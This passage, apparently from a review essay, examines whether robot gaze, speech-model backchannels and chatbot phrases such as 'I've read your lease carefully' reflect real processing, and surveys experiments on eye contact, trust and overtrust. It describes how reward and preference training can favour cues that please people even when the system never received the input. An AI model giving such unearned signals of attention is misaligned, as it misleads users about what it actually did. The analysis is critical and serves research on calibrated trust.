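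The network learned from webcam recordings. Its main training used about 27 minutes of one person performing six set behaviours. In one, the person lowers their head and scans slowly from side to side, which the paper describes as expressing contemplation. In another, the person's head is up, which it describes as expressing alertness. The team designed the recordings to elicit these movements, so the person may not have been contemplating anything.

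Training adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the loss. In words, it is

loss = movement error + 0.0001 × code penalty + 0.1 × blink error

The movement error is the average squared difference between the joint positions the network generates and those of the recorded person. The blink error grows when the network predicts blinks at the wrong moments. The code penalty keeps the compressed codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random gives a plausible variation on the movement. A second stage of training uses the same loss but feeds the network its own output, because small errors otherwise build up. The loss falls as the robot's movement becomes more like the person's. None of its terms measures whether the robot looked at the right thing or whether any software used the images.

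The training worked by that measure. When every controller received the correct eye direction, the network's typical error was under 1 degree per joint, compared with nearly 8 degrees for a hand-written controller that coordinated eyes and head. Hu and colleagues collected no ratings from observers, so they do not claim that people find the movement more natural. They leave it to later studies to test whether people can tell what the robot is attending to.

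The robot's gaze still gives some evidence of what it is processing, because the cameras are in its eyes and the first stage works from their images. If the eyes turn to a visitor's face and stay there, the vision-language model has probably selected her, and the same call to the model produces any spoken reply. This links gaze to processing more closely than in the bench robot. But the model is instructed to return a face, so the eyes settle on hers whether her words or her movements led the model to choose her. The tracker also keeps following her face between calls, when the larger model may be processing nothing. The blinks and head tilt come from human statistics and random draws, so they are no evidence of what the robot is processing.

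### Listening sounds in speech models

Speech models learn to say "mhm" in much the same way. A full-duplex model processes the user's speech while generating its own, so it can say "mhm" while the user is talking. Many such models learn these backchannels incidentally, from training on conversations. Others predict them explicitly. *Yeah, Un, Oh* (2024) describes a backchannel predictor adapted from a model that predicts when each speaker will be talking.

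*Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to two existing full-duplex models. Many times a second, the network reads the larger model's internal activity and estimates the probability that a backchannel should start in the next instant. If the probability crosses a threshold, the software makes the model start one, and the model supplies the "yeah", "right" or "uh-huh". The operator can adjust the threshold. On one benchmark, the larger model produced about three times as many backchannels at the lowest threshold tested as at the highest, with the same network and the same speech.

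The team trained the model on some 2,000 hours of recorded English conversation. They added backchannels copied from elsewhere at points where the listener had been silent for at least 1.5 seconds and the speaker went on talking. The model therefore learned partly from acknowledgements that no listener gave at that point. Raters scored how appropriate the backchannels were in 35 short clips, and gave the model's 4.37 out of 5 and the original human ones 4.34. Backchannels inserted at random points still scored 3.77, which suggests that people who overhear a conversation are not very demanding about where an "uh-huh" falls.

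These sounds do depend on the user's voice, since the network reads activity that the incoming audio helps to produce. Züfle and colleagues did not test whether a backchannel is more likely when the model has processed the speaker's meaning correctly. That a model can give a well-timed "yeah" to a sentence it has misinterpreted is an inference, but other systems make it a fairly safe one:

- *CounselPlex* (2026) describes a counselling model that gave no backchannels at all, because its training conversations had none that overlapped with the client's speech. A variant trained with added backchannels began to give them. The silent version was already processing what clients said.
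- Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026), in *F-Actor*, trained a model that takes the number of backchannels as part of its written instructions. An operator can ask for exactly four before the user has said a word.
- *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026) reports that many full-duplex models get the rhythm of conversation convincingly right while what they say is incoherent. It attributes this to a shortage of recordings with each speaker on a separate channel.

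A model can also produce the cue after being told not to. In a transcript from *Instruct-FD* (2026), a tester told the full-duplex model Moshi not to backchannel or interrupt, but it spoke over the user within three seconds.

Some training data now contain no human listeners. For *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026), software agents wrote roughly 140,000 dialogues under rules that triggered interruptions and backchannels, and a speech synthesiser read them out. A model trained on these dialogues learns to make listener sounds when those rules would trigger them.

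Other developers train the timing by trial and error. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning damaged what their model said so much that it repeated itself. They instead reduced the model's whole vocabulary to two states, speaking and silent, and rewarded only the pattern of the two. This protects the content by keeping it out of the reward, but it also means that a meaningful "right" and an empty one receive the same reward.

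### Reward for seeing and reward for a response

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. An early gaze system, which Lathuilière, Massé and colleagues (2017) describe in *Neural Network Based Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Gaze Control in Human-Robot Interaction*, paid a NAO robot for what its camera could see. The camera is in the head, and at each step the robot either turns the head a little or keeps it still. The reward is

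reward = number of faces in view + α × (1 if someone speaking is in view, otherwise 0)

The reward counts only faces if α is 0. Setting α to 1 makes one person talking worth as much as two silent people. The robot can earn the reward without anyone reacting to it, and the first phase of training took place in a simulation. The robot turns towards a person because that brings her into the image, so its gaze is a fair sign that she is in the camera's view. The reward does not depend on whether any other software uses the image.

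Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017), in *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot with rewards that depended on how people responded. Their Pepper robot spent 14 days in places such as a cafeteria and a reception area, choosing between waiting, looking at a person, waving and offering a handshake. The reward, based on a touch sensor under a woollen glove on its right hand, was 1 for a successful handshake, −0.1 for a failed one and 0 for the other three actions.

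Looking at someone could therefore increase the robot's reward only by making a later handshake more likely. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a stranger accepts the robot's hand 30% of the time, or 50% if it looks at her first. The expected reward for offering the hand at once is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23. For looking first, it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, minus 1% because the system discounts later rewards slightly. Since this is still higher, the robot would learn to look first.

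The stranger responds to what she can see. If a second robot gave her the same look but its software did nothing with the images, it would earn the same reward as long as she was just as likely to shake its hand. Training of this kind can therefore select for cues that please people, whether or not those cues are informative. This is an inference from the reward, not a finding by Qureshi and colleagues, and it does not hold when a robot must perceive the person to get the rewarded response. Their robot, for example, lost reward if it offered its hand to someone who was busy photographing it, so it had to use its cameras to pick the moment.

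Other early systems came closer to rewarding the cue itself. Mitsunaga and colleagues adjusted a robot's gaze, distance and timing using a reward that included how long the person looked at the robot. Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement*, trained a policy for when a robot should laugh. Its input was acoustic features of the last second of speech, such as pitch and loudness, without the words. Its reward was a measure of engagement that counted eye contact, smooth turn-taking and listener responses, including laughs. It learned from about ten hours of recordings of actors, in which the reward tended to be higher while someone was laughing. One version of the policy produced a laugh of 198 seconds and a better version produced one of 46 seconds, while the longest human laugh in the recordings lasted 9 seconds.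 Hussain and colleagues had not yet tested the policies on people, but the results show how a reward for engagement can lead a policy to exaggerate a cue when it has no access to what the speaker said.

In a Berkeley paper also called *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) trained a mechanical eyeball alongside a robot arm. The arm learned to copy recorded demonstrations using only the eye's images, and the eye was rewarded more the closer the arm's predicted path came to the demonstrated one. With no examples of human gaze to copy, the eye learned to search for a towel and then switch to the bucket where the towel had to go. This is about as close to a contingent cue as any published robot gaze comes, because the arm works from the images the eye collects. If such an arm were handling brackets, a worker beside it would mostly see the eye pointing at the brackets, and would be right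 to conclude that it was not watching her hand.

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters. Software chose among six ways of speaking, which combined three speeds with short or detailed answers, and gradually favoured those that succeeded most often. The team tested three rewards: a rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each reward led to a different favourite. Fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate at keeping people talking for at least two turns (60%), but it never led to thanks or a goodbye in the eight encounters where the software tried it while being rewarded for those endings. The robot's main job was to give directions, and none of the rewards measured whether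 the directions were right.

The experiment varied speech, not gaze, but designers could use the same method on any cue. *HAPI* (2025) applies a related method to a robot's face, using people's choices between pairs of expressions to tune how the robot displays six emotions.

### Preference training in language models

Developers of chatbots also use choices between pairs. In the standard procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a second model that assigns each answer a score, *r*. The scores are meant to predict the choices:

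P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher scores. Suppose two answers to the tenant's question about her lease are identical, except that one begins "I've read your lease carefully". If raters choose that one 60% of the time, its score will be about 0.4 higher, and training will make the phrase more common. The score comes from the text of the answer, so the phrase raises it by the same amount even when the upload failed and the model never received the lease.

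Preference training is well documented, but the claim that it makes chatbots say "I understand" more often is an inference. Raters might dislike such phrases as padding. They might also check an answer about a lease's break clause and reject it if it is wrong, in which case the training also rewards processing the lease. The phrases are common in the human writing that language models learn from first, so a model may use them before anyone has rated its answers. A developer could separate the effect of this early learning from that of preference training by counting the phrases before and after preference training, both with and without the lease supplied.

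The evidence of this practice is more direct for listening sounds. *CharDuplex* (2026) reports that preference training was used to improve how the speech model SALMONN-omni handles interruptions and backchannels, and that another method, DuplexPO, includes a separate reward for backchanneling.

### A test of contingency

Someone who cannot read the design can still experiment on the machine by removing the input that a cue suggests it is using and seeing whether the cue persists. This test is an illustration, not an established audit.

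The tester has to block the input that the machine uses for its task. If she covers the camera that guides the bench robot's arm, the eyes will still track her face, which shows that their contact is no evidence of what the arm's software receives. Covering the face detector's camera instead will stop the eyes from tracking her, but that shows only that they depend on that camera. With a voice assistant, she can mute the microphone and keep moving her lips. Any nods or murmurs that continue must come from a timer or the camera.

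Irrelevant input tests a cue of attention more strictly than no input does. A mannequin head can replace a face, as in the work of Rubies and colleagues in Lleida. A recording of nonsense words with the rhythm of ordinary speech can show whether a machine's "mhm" depends on more than pitch and pauses. The tenant can upload a cake recipe under her lease's file name and ask about the break clause. If the chatbot replies that it has read the lease carefully, she can disregard that phrase in future.

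The tester needs repeated trials to compare rates. If the eyes meet hers in 18 of 20 trials with the arm's camera open and in 17 of 20 with it covered, the ratio is barely above 1, far below the 3 the worker needed before skipping a check. The tester should also wait a few seconds after each change, since a tracker like Columbia's may hold its last target for a while.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a robot whose software never tracks a hand could still pass with the lens covered. Its manufacturer could program the eyes to close whenever the arm's camera goes dark. To catch that, the tester would have to leave the lens clear and move her hand in and out of the camera's view.

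## Experiments on robot eye contact and gaze

Removing a robot's input can show what its gaze depends on. Experimenters test how the gaze affects people by varying where the robot looks while keeping its words and task the same. They have measured the effect through trust ratings, money, reaction times and lies, and the results are not always consistent across these measures.

### Taking advice from a robot

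In *Robot Pressure*, Stanton and Stevens (2014) had 59 psychology students, 51 of them women, play a computer version of the shell game alongside a NAO robot. The program hid an object under one of three cups and shuffled the cups for four seconds at one of four speeds. The robot then asked for the student's answer, looking at the student on half of the trials and at the monitor on the rest. The students believed they were helping to test the robot's vision, but a hidden person was controlling the robot (a "Wizard of Oz" study).

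The robot volunteered an opinion on 16 of the 48 trials. On eight of these it agreed with a correct answer or corrected a wrong one, and on the other eight it suggested a wrong answer. Students switched to the robot's answer 16% of the time at the slowest speed and 32% at the fastest. They switched more often when the robot looked at them, as Stanton and Stevens had predicted, but only at the fastest speed. At the three slower speeds, they switched less often when it looked at them.

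Stanton and Stevens suggest that this matches an older finding that direct gaze makes people more likely to comply with reasonable requests but less likely to comply with unreasonable ones. Asking someone to abandon an answer she is sure of may seem unreasonable. They also think the gaze put students under pressure. When the robot looked at them, students answered 0.6 seconds sooner, and their own first answers were better at medium speed but worse at the two highest speeds.

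The result is fragile. Nobody predicted the pattern, and its p-value was 0.039, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4% of the time. Speed was also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Students did better at the fastest speed than at the next fastest, so the claim that gaze raises trust on hard decisions rests on a speed that was not the hardest.

The robot was also a poor adviser. On the helpful trials it contradicted only students who were wrong, but on the unhelpful ones it contradicted everyone. A student whose first answer was right half of the time would hear about four helpful contradictions and eight unhelpful ones. If she was right 90% of the time, ten out of eleven contradictions would be unhelpful. Switching more often under the robot's gaze could therefore be a sign of overtrust, but Stanton and Stevens counted switches to right and wrong answers together.

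Their follow-up, *Don't stare at me* (2017), varied the amount of gaze. The robot looked away, stared constantly, or looked at the participant only when they disagreed. Stanton and Stevens expected the robot that looked only during disagreements to be the most persuasive, since staring can seem threatening and averted eyes can seem dishonest. It was no more persuasive than the robot that looked away. Women were least likely to trust the robot that stared. According to Western Sydney University's *Women; they just don't trust robots* (2017), women became noticeably uncomfortable when it stared and kept their own answers, while staring had no apparent effect on men. Most of the students in the 2014 experiment were women, so its results may not apply equally to men.

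Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, did separate right advice from wrong. They used iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT). Forty-nine people sorted blue and yellow cubes into two containers. Two coloured bars showed which container was correct, but on hard trials the bars differed by only 1 or 4 percentage points. Before each choice, iCub looked straight ahead at the participant and then turned its head and eyes towards one container. It picked the correct container on 80% of trials for one group and on 50%, no better than chance, for the other. On hard trials, the groups made these errors:

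| How often the robot's gaze was right | Errors when it was right | Errors when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% |

On easy trials, both groups made errors only 3% to 5% of the time, whatever the robot did. People evidently followed the robot's gaze when they were unsure and the robot had a good record, which misled them when the gaze was wrong.

This shows reliance, but not clearly overtrust. Across all the hard trials, the group with the 80% robot erred about 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 31% = 19% of the time, compared with 21% for the group with the random robot. Always following the 80% robot would have meant a 20% error rate. The robot therefore prevented roughly as many mistakes when it was right as it caused when it was wrong.

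The other group largely learned to ignore the random robot. They saw a message after every trial showing whether they were correct, feedback that the worker at the bench lacks. The experiment shows that people can learn how reliable a robot's gaze is when the feedback is quick and clear. It does not show whether eye contact made participants rely on the robot more, because iCub looked at every participant before turning.

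### Ratings and money

Kaiser, Schallner and Manewitsch (2023), in *Eye Contact Matters for Consumer Trust*, ran a much larger experiment at the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions. They recruited 4,500 people in the United States for an online session with one of nine financial advisers. An actress, a filmed Furhat (a robot head with a projected face), a virtual robot with a human face and a virtual robot with a plastic face each appeared in two versions, with and without eye contact. The ninth adviser was a text website. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary sum to invest, and the simulated result affected their pay.

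People who had eye contact with a robot rated it higher for trust, competence and liking. They were also more satisfied and more willing to recommend the service. But the differences were only 0.13 to 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment was large enough to detect differences this small even if they hardly matter in practice. Eye contact did not significantly change how much money people invested.

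Kaiser and colleagues report a weak indirect link between eye contact and investment, in which eye contact raised trust and people with more trust invested more. This does not establish that eye contact changed anyone's investment, because trusting people may invest more for other reasons. The researchers advise companies to include eye contact, calling it "essential for trust and satisfaction", which is a stronger claim than their results support. They also did not compare people's trust with the quality of the financial advice, so it is unclear whether the higher trust ratings were too high.

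Eyes can affect trust even when their direction does not change. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), participants in Sheffield sat facing a Furhat robot and rated eight faces that differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow width. Eye shape affected both the trust ratings and the money participants entrusted to the robot in an investment game. Eye size alone had no significant effect. Because eye shape can affect trust without being evidence of attention or competence, an experiment that compares a robot with eyes to one without cannot attribute the difference to gaze. Participants saw all eight faces in turn, which may have encouraged them to compare the faces and adjust their investments accordingly.

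Some people infer competence from gaze. In *Do you wanna dance?*, a study of robots that advise pharmacy customers on medicines, participants trusted the robot less when its gaze was not what they expected, and began to doubt whether its advice was accurate. But gaze could also increase trust, because participants did not feel judged by the robot as they might by a disapproving pharmacist. These are opinions rather than measured effects, but they support the idea that unexpected gaze can make a robot seem less competent.

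### Gaze cueing

A look to one side tends to draw other people's attention the same way. Psychologists call this gaze cueing and measure it by asking people to identify a target that appears either where a face has looked or on the opposite side:

gaze-cueing effect = reaction time on the opposite side − reaction time on the gazed-at side

A positive number means that the person's attention followed the gaze. People can glance where someone looks without believing anything about them, so this is not enough to conclude that the person trusted the face.

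Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018), in *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, placed the robot iCub between two screens. It either made eye contact or looked down, then turned its head to one side, and a V or a T appeared on one screen. In one experiment, the letter appeared on the gazed-at side half the time, a second after the head turn. The cueing effect was about 30 milliseconds after eye contact. Without eye contact it was 6 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero.

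In another experiment, the letter appeared half a second after the robot turned, and only a quarter of the time on the side it looked toward, so following its gaze was a bad strategy. People did not follow the gaze after eye contact with the robot, but without eye contact a small cueing effect of 9 milliseconds remained. Kompatsiari and colleagues think that eye contact helped people suppress the reflex to follow the gaze. If so, eye contact does not simply make people more likely to follow a robot's gaze. However, each analysis covered only 33 people, and the experiments differed in timing as well as in how often the letter appeared where the robot looked.

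After each block of trials, participants rated how engaged they felt with the robot. Ratings were higher with eye contact in both experiments, at 7.1 against 5.8 when the robot's gaze was right half the time and 6.1 against 5.7 when it was usually wrong. The ratings did not correlate with the cueing effect, so feeling engaged with a robot and following its gaze seem to be largely separate.

Eye contact seems to change gaze cueing only when the robot is physically present. In later experiments, published in 2025, people who saw iCub on a flat screen followed its gaze in every condition, and eye contact made no difference. The physical robot and the on-screen robot were tested in separate experiments, so differences in timing or participants might explain part of the contrast.

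Rüppel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot's gaze directed attention mainly when people believed the robot could see the target, as well as conflicting results on whether robot gaze shifts attention reflexively at all. In their own word game, players took an average of 1.38 seconds to look at a word the NAO robot had proposed, whether the robot mostly looked at them or at the board. With only ten players, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The robot also said the word aloud, so players hardly needed its gaze to know what to look for.

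A robot's gaze can be more effective when it fits the goal of the interaction. In a second experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues, a voice mentioned a drink or the laundry, and iCub looked at a bottle of juice or of fabric softener. The 39 participants whose data the team analysed responded faster on the gazed-at side only when the bottle matched the request. The gaze did not predict where the target would appear, so following it was a habit of attention rather than a useful strategy.

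People also read eye contact as a message. Caruana and colleagues asked 137 people to play a building game with an on-screen partner and judge whether it was asking for a block or just inspecting one. According to Flinders University's *Eyes on the prize*, they were most likely to see a request when the partner looked at a block, made eye contact, and then looked back at the same block. The order of the looks mattered more than their number. People responded much the same way to a human figure and to a robot modelled on iCub, which suggests that they apply human expectations to a robot's gaze even when they can see it is a robot.

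### Decisions and honesty

In an experiment by Belkaid and colleagues (2021), people played a game of chicken against the robot iCub. Two simulated cars drove towards each other, and each player had to choose whether to yield or keep going. Kompatsiari (2022), one of the researchers, writes that the 40 participants had to look at the robot before each choice, and that it either met their gaze or looked away.

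Participants responded more slowly when the iCub robot looked at them. According to Robohub, a robotics news site, they may have been thinking harder about what iCub would do, or trying to ignore a distracting face. IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* warns that social signals could distract people in factories and air traffic control. In a related experiment that measured brain activity during a gaze-cueing task, people seemed to suppress irrelevant information less well after mutual gaze, according to the summary in *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations*. This fits the possibility that a robot's face distracts a worker from the robot's arm without changing how much the worker trusts it.

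But students in the shell game answered faster when NAO looked at them. NAO's gaze may have hurried them because the robot was asking a question, whereas iCub was an opponent whose next move participants had to predict. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021), in *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied lies told to a robot. An on-screen iCub tried to repeat a sequence of colours, and participants told it whether each choice was right. The truth always earned them €0.05. A lie earned €0.15 two thirds of the time and lost €0.15 when the program "caught" it, so its expected value was also €0.05. The robot then looked up at the participant or to the side, regardless of whether the lie was caught.

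The 30 people in the analysis told the truth on 73% of trials. After a lie, they were more likely to be honest on the next trial if the robot had looked at them, but its gaze made no significant difference after an honest answer. The p-value for the effect after lies was 0.025, exactly at the threshold Schellen and colleagues had set to account for running two tests, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

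When asked why iCub sometimes looked at them, 23 of the 33 original participants said it was showing doubt or suspicion, and only one suspected that the looks were random. Most had inferred something like attention from looks that had nothing to do with whether anyone had caught them. But the experiment measured how honestly people treated the robot, not how far they trusted it, and a person who feels watched by a robot may still think its advice is useless.

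### When a cue reduces trust

Cues borrowed from people can also make a robot seem less trustworthy. Psychologists and roboticists in Boston first had pairs of students talk for five minutes and then play a game in which each student had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each if given to the partner. Students who more often touched their hands, touched their face, crossed their arms and leaned back tended to give fewer tokens. The four gestures predicted this only in combination.

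The researchers then programmed the gestures into Nexi, a humanoid robot under hidden human control. Sixty-four people talked with Nexi for ten minutes before playing the same game. For about half, the robot performed each of the four gestures one to three times, while for the rest it made other conversational movements. In both groups, face-tracking software kept the robot's gaze on the participant's face. People who saw the four gestures rated Nexi as less trustworthy, though they liked it just as much. People who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer.

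The students' gestures were weak evidence of how generous they would be, while Nexi's were scripted and gave no evidence of its generosity. The experiment therefore shows that people apply what they know about human gestures to a robot even when that knowledge doesn't hold for it, and that steady gaze is not enough to cancel the effect. It cannot show that the people who trusted Nexi more were wrong to do so, because the robot had no settled policy of giving that their trust could match.

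Eye contact from humans can also make people either easier or harder to persuade. Stanton and Stevens cite studies in which people were more likely to take a leaflet from someone who looked them in the eye, and drivers were more likely to stop for a hitchhiker who did. Kreysa and colleagues (2016) found that a speaker's direct gaze can make doubtful statements more believable, but Chen and colleagues (2013) found that eye contact can increase resistance to persuasion. Both findings could hold if eye contact helps a speaker when the listener has no firm opinion but seems like pressure when she disagrees. This explanation would also fit the shell game if students were less sure of their answers at the fastest speed, but it is a conjecture.

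Direct gaze is weak evidence of honesty even in people. Stanton and Stevens report that liars make more eye contact, exploiting the common belief that they look away.

### Eyes on an industrial robot

The experiment closest to the assembly bench took place in virtual reality. *The robot eyes don't have it* (Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used a realistic model of Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot with a screen for a face. Across 40 trials, 38 people took a tool from its hand. The screen showed eyes in half of the trials and was off in the others, and the robot stood either close enough to reach the person or farther away. The eyes followed the robot's moving hand, so the experiment tested the effect of having eyes rather than the effect of eye contact.

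The robot's eyes raised average trust by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the ratings. Task completion time, the standard measure of performance, was slightly longer when the robot had eyes, particularly when it stood farther away.

Pilacinski and colleagues suggest that the eyes were distracting. They also treat pupil size as a sign of trust, and they take people's smaller pupils when the robot had eyes as a sign that working with it was less comfortable. Pupil size is hard to interpret here because a lit screen may be brighter than a dark one, which could shrink the pupils by itself, although the ambient lighting in the scene stayed the same. Taking longer is also ambiguous, since someone working near a real arm might be wise to slow down.

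Trust was no lower when Baxter was close enough to touch people, perhaps because a virtual arm cannot hurt anyone. The robot also never failed, so the result provides little evidence about whether eyes would make a worker less careful beside an arm that sometimes fails. Pilacinski and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a real one-armed robot also found that animated eyes improved neither people's performance nor how they saw the robot. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) tested 42 participants in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* and found that even eyes that indicate where an arm will move next did not significantly change trust.

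In 2021, Roesler and colleagues combined 78 studies of humanlike design more generally and found a medium-sized positive effect overall, conventionally about half a standard deviation. But according to Pilacinski and colleagues, the analysis found no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance, and the effects on behaviour varied greatly between studies. An earlier analysis by Hancock and colleagues focused on trust. According to Stanton and Stevens, its main conclusion was that reliable and predictable performance mattered most, although humanlike features could also have an influence.

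These averages mix gaze with faces, voices, names and body shapes, so they cannot isolate the effect of eye contact. The overall benefit that Roesler and colleagues found is several times as large as the effect of Baxter's eyes on trust, but the two figures measure different things. Adding eyes to a robot could easily bring less benefit than the averages for humanlike robots suggest.

### Which effects repeat

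The most consistent result is that people give a robot slightly better ratings when it makes eye contact. They did so in both cueing experiments with iCub and in the Nuremberg study. The Nuremberg evidence is the most convincing because each person saw only one adviser. People who meet the same robot with and without eye contact can often guess what the experimenter is comparing and may adjust their answers to fit.

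Effects on behaviour are much less consistent. Eye contact did not significantly change how much people invested, and in the shell game it had opposite effects at different speeds of play. It made people respond faster in one game and slower in another. In one experiment, staring put off women but apparently not men, which was not the predicted result. Since the tasks, robots and measures differed, these results do not necessarily contradict one another, but they give designers little basis for predicting how eye contact will affect behaviour in a new setting.

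Only some effects depend on the robot's physical presence. Eye contact changed gaze cueing only when iCub was in the room, but an on-screen iCub could still make people more honest after a lie, and on-screen advisers still received higher ratings. Experiments with on-screen robots therefore can't simply replace experiments with physical ones, because they may underestimate some of a physical robot's effects.

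### Which experiments can show overtrust

An experiment can detect overtrust caused by eye contact only if it varies the eye contact, makes the robot wrong some of the time, and measures separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. In a hypothetical experiment, eye contact might raise the rate at which people follow right advice from 60% to 70%, and wrong advice from 20% to 30%. The robot would then be more persuasive, but people would be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

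Whether that does harm depends on how often the robot is right. If it is right 80% of the time, eye contact leads people to follow eight more pieces of correct advice and two more pieces of wrong advice in every hundred. If it is right only 20% of the time, they follow two more correct pieces and eight more wrong ones.

Most of these experiments fail at least one of the three requirements. The Nuremberg advisers and the virtual Baxter made no known errors. The cueing experiments included misleading gaze but measured where people directed their attention, not whether they believed the robot. Schellen and colleagues measured participants' honesty. The token game with Nexi had no correct level of trust.

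The 2014 shell game comes closest, since it varied gaze and included deliberately wrong advice. An analysis that separated switches to wrong answers from switches to right ones could show whether the robot's gaze misled students. Perez-Osorio and colleagues made this separation but kept eye contact the same throughout. They could test the effect of eye contact by having iCub look down on half the trials before it turns to a container, as it did in the cueing experiments. Manor and colleagues combined a robot's errors with a broader set of attentive behaviours, which tests the link between attention and trust more directly but does not isolate gaze.

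## Experiments that set attentiveness against competence

Manor and colleagues varied a robotic dog's attentiveness and competence to test whether an attentive manner can make up for poor work.

### A robotic dog that follows and fails

Eighty students each met one of four versions of the dog, 20 per version. Student and robot first had to decipher a two-word message in an outdoor area 30 metres square. Ten cubes hidden there showed symbols and the letters they stood for, but only five helped with the message. The two took turns searching, and when the dog found a cube, it stood beside the cube and spun on the spot. The competent versions found useful cubes, while the incompetent versions found only one useful cube and otherwise found useless cubes or nothing.

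During the student's turns, the attentive versions followed close behind. If the student found a useful cube, the dog ran and hopped in a "happy dance". If the cube was useless, the dog shook and then hung its head. The inattentive versions kept their distance and did not react.

The students then worked on nine reasoning puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing and four possible answers. The dog stood next to the answer it recommended before the student chose. It was right on the three easiest puzzles and wrong on five of the other six, regardless of how well it had searched. Nobody told the students which answers were correct. Manor and colleagues counted how often a student picked the same wrong answer as the dog on the five puzzles it got wrong.

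Neither competence nor attentiveness had a significant effect on this count by itself, but there was a significant interaction (F = 4.61, p = 0.035), meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Students whose dog had searched well followed its wrong answers about equally often whatever its manner. Students whose dog had searched badly followed them more often if it had been attentive, and did not differ significantly from those with a competent dog. The same pattern was stronger in a questionnaire on cognitive trust (F = 12.96, p < 0.001). It also appeared in interviews, where most students talked about whether they could rely on the dog's ability:

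| How the dog searched | Its manner | Described high cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Attentive | 72% |
| Well | Inattentive | 68% |
| Badly | Attentive | 68% |
| Badly | Inattentive | 30% |

Students with the attentive but incompetent dog gave social reasons for trusting it. One said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is", which goes from attention to competence in a single sentence. Another admitted that the dog wasn't always right but said "it made me feel that I could count on it". Others excused its mistakes because they made mistakes too. With the inattentive dog, a student who saw it fail "lost all confidence in it". (The paper attributes quotations from both a competent and an incompetent group to participant 63, although each student met only one version, so at least one label is wrong.)

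### Did the attentive dog also look more skilled?

The happy dance complicates this result. A dog that celebrates when a student finds a useful cube, and hangs its head over a useless one, appears to know which symbols the message needs, which is the skill the incompetent dog was supposed to lack. It brought the student useless cubes on its own turns, but it reacted correctly to the cubes the student found. A student could reasonably conclude that the dog read symbols well and was just bad at finding cubes, and reading symbols is arguably closer to solving puzzles than finding cubes is.

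"Attentiveness" in this experiment combined following, emotional display and accurate feedback. Manor and colleagues asked students to rate the dog's competence, but they report the ratings only for good and bad searchers, not for attentive and inattentive dogs. A test with a dog that followed students without reacting to their cubes would show whether attention alone was enough.

A hidden operator also controlled the dog, and had to watch the students to make it follow them and react on time. So the student who felt that the dog had sensed her was partly right, because the operator, not the robot, was paying attention to her. The operator also knew which version each student was supposed to meet, and may have made the attentive dog livelier or better timed than the script required.

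The statistics also leave room for doubt. Among students with an incompetent dog, the difference in following wrong advice between the attentive and inattentive versions had a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The test was cautious, which somewhat strengthens the result, but each student had only five chances to follow wrong advice. The claim that attentiveness fully made up for incompetence is even weaker, because it rests on finding no significant difference between groups of 20, and comparisons of that size usually miss a medium-sized difference.

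The questionnaire result is much firmer. Attentiveness affected ratings of cognitive trust even more than competence did (F = 34.04 against 6.76). On nine-point scales, however, the attentive dogs scored 3.4 points higher for warmth than the inattentive ones, while the good searchers scored only 1.5 points higher for competence than the bad ones. Because the experiment compared a large difference in manner with a smaller difference in perceived skill, it does not show that attentiveness is more important in general.

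### Advice on a different task

The robot dog gave equally bad puzzle advice in all four groups, so every student who adopted one of its wrong answers relied on it too much, even if their dog had searched well. Finding cubes in a yard is little evidence that a robot can work out abstract patterns, but the students extended their trust from one task to the other, a failure of what Lee and See call functional specificity. A good search record misled them about as much as a friendly manner did. Students whose dog was neither competent nor attentive were the least misled.

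The experiment did not measure how often people would have given the same wrong answers without the robot dog. Someone who misreads a puzzle and picks one of its three wrong answers at random will match the robot's wrong answer a third of the time. Random assignment should spread these coincidences evenly over the four groups, so they don't explain the interaction. But the raw rate of matching answers still overstates how much people relied on the robot.

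Feedback might have changed the result. *Trust Interplay*, by Manor, Parush and Erel, describes an earlier experiment in which people adjusted their trust sensibly when they could see a robot's errors and the robot did nothing to charm them. Thirty students solved 12 puzzles of the same kind next to a robot resembling a desk lamp. After each puzzle, the screen showed whether the student and the robot had been right. The robot always answered correctly for one group, answered wrongly on eight puzzles for another, and gave no answers to the third. The students were then asked whether they would trust its solution to a difficult task. Seven out of ten said yes to the accurate robot, two out of ten to the silent one and one out of ten to the inaccurate one.

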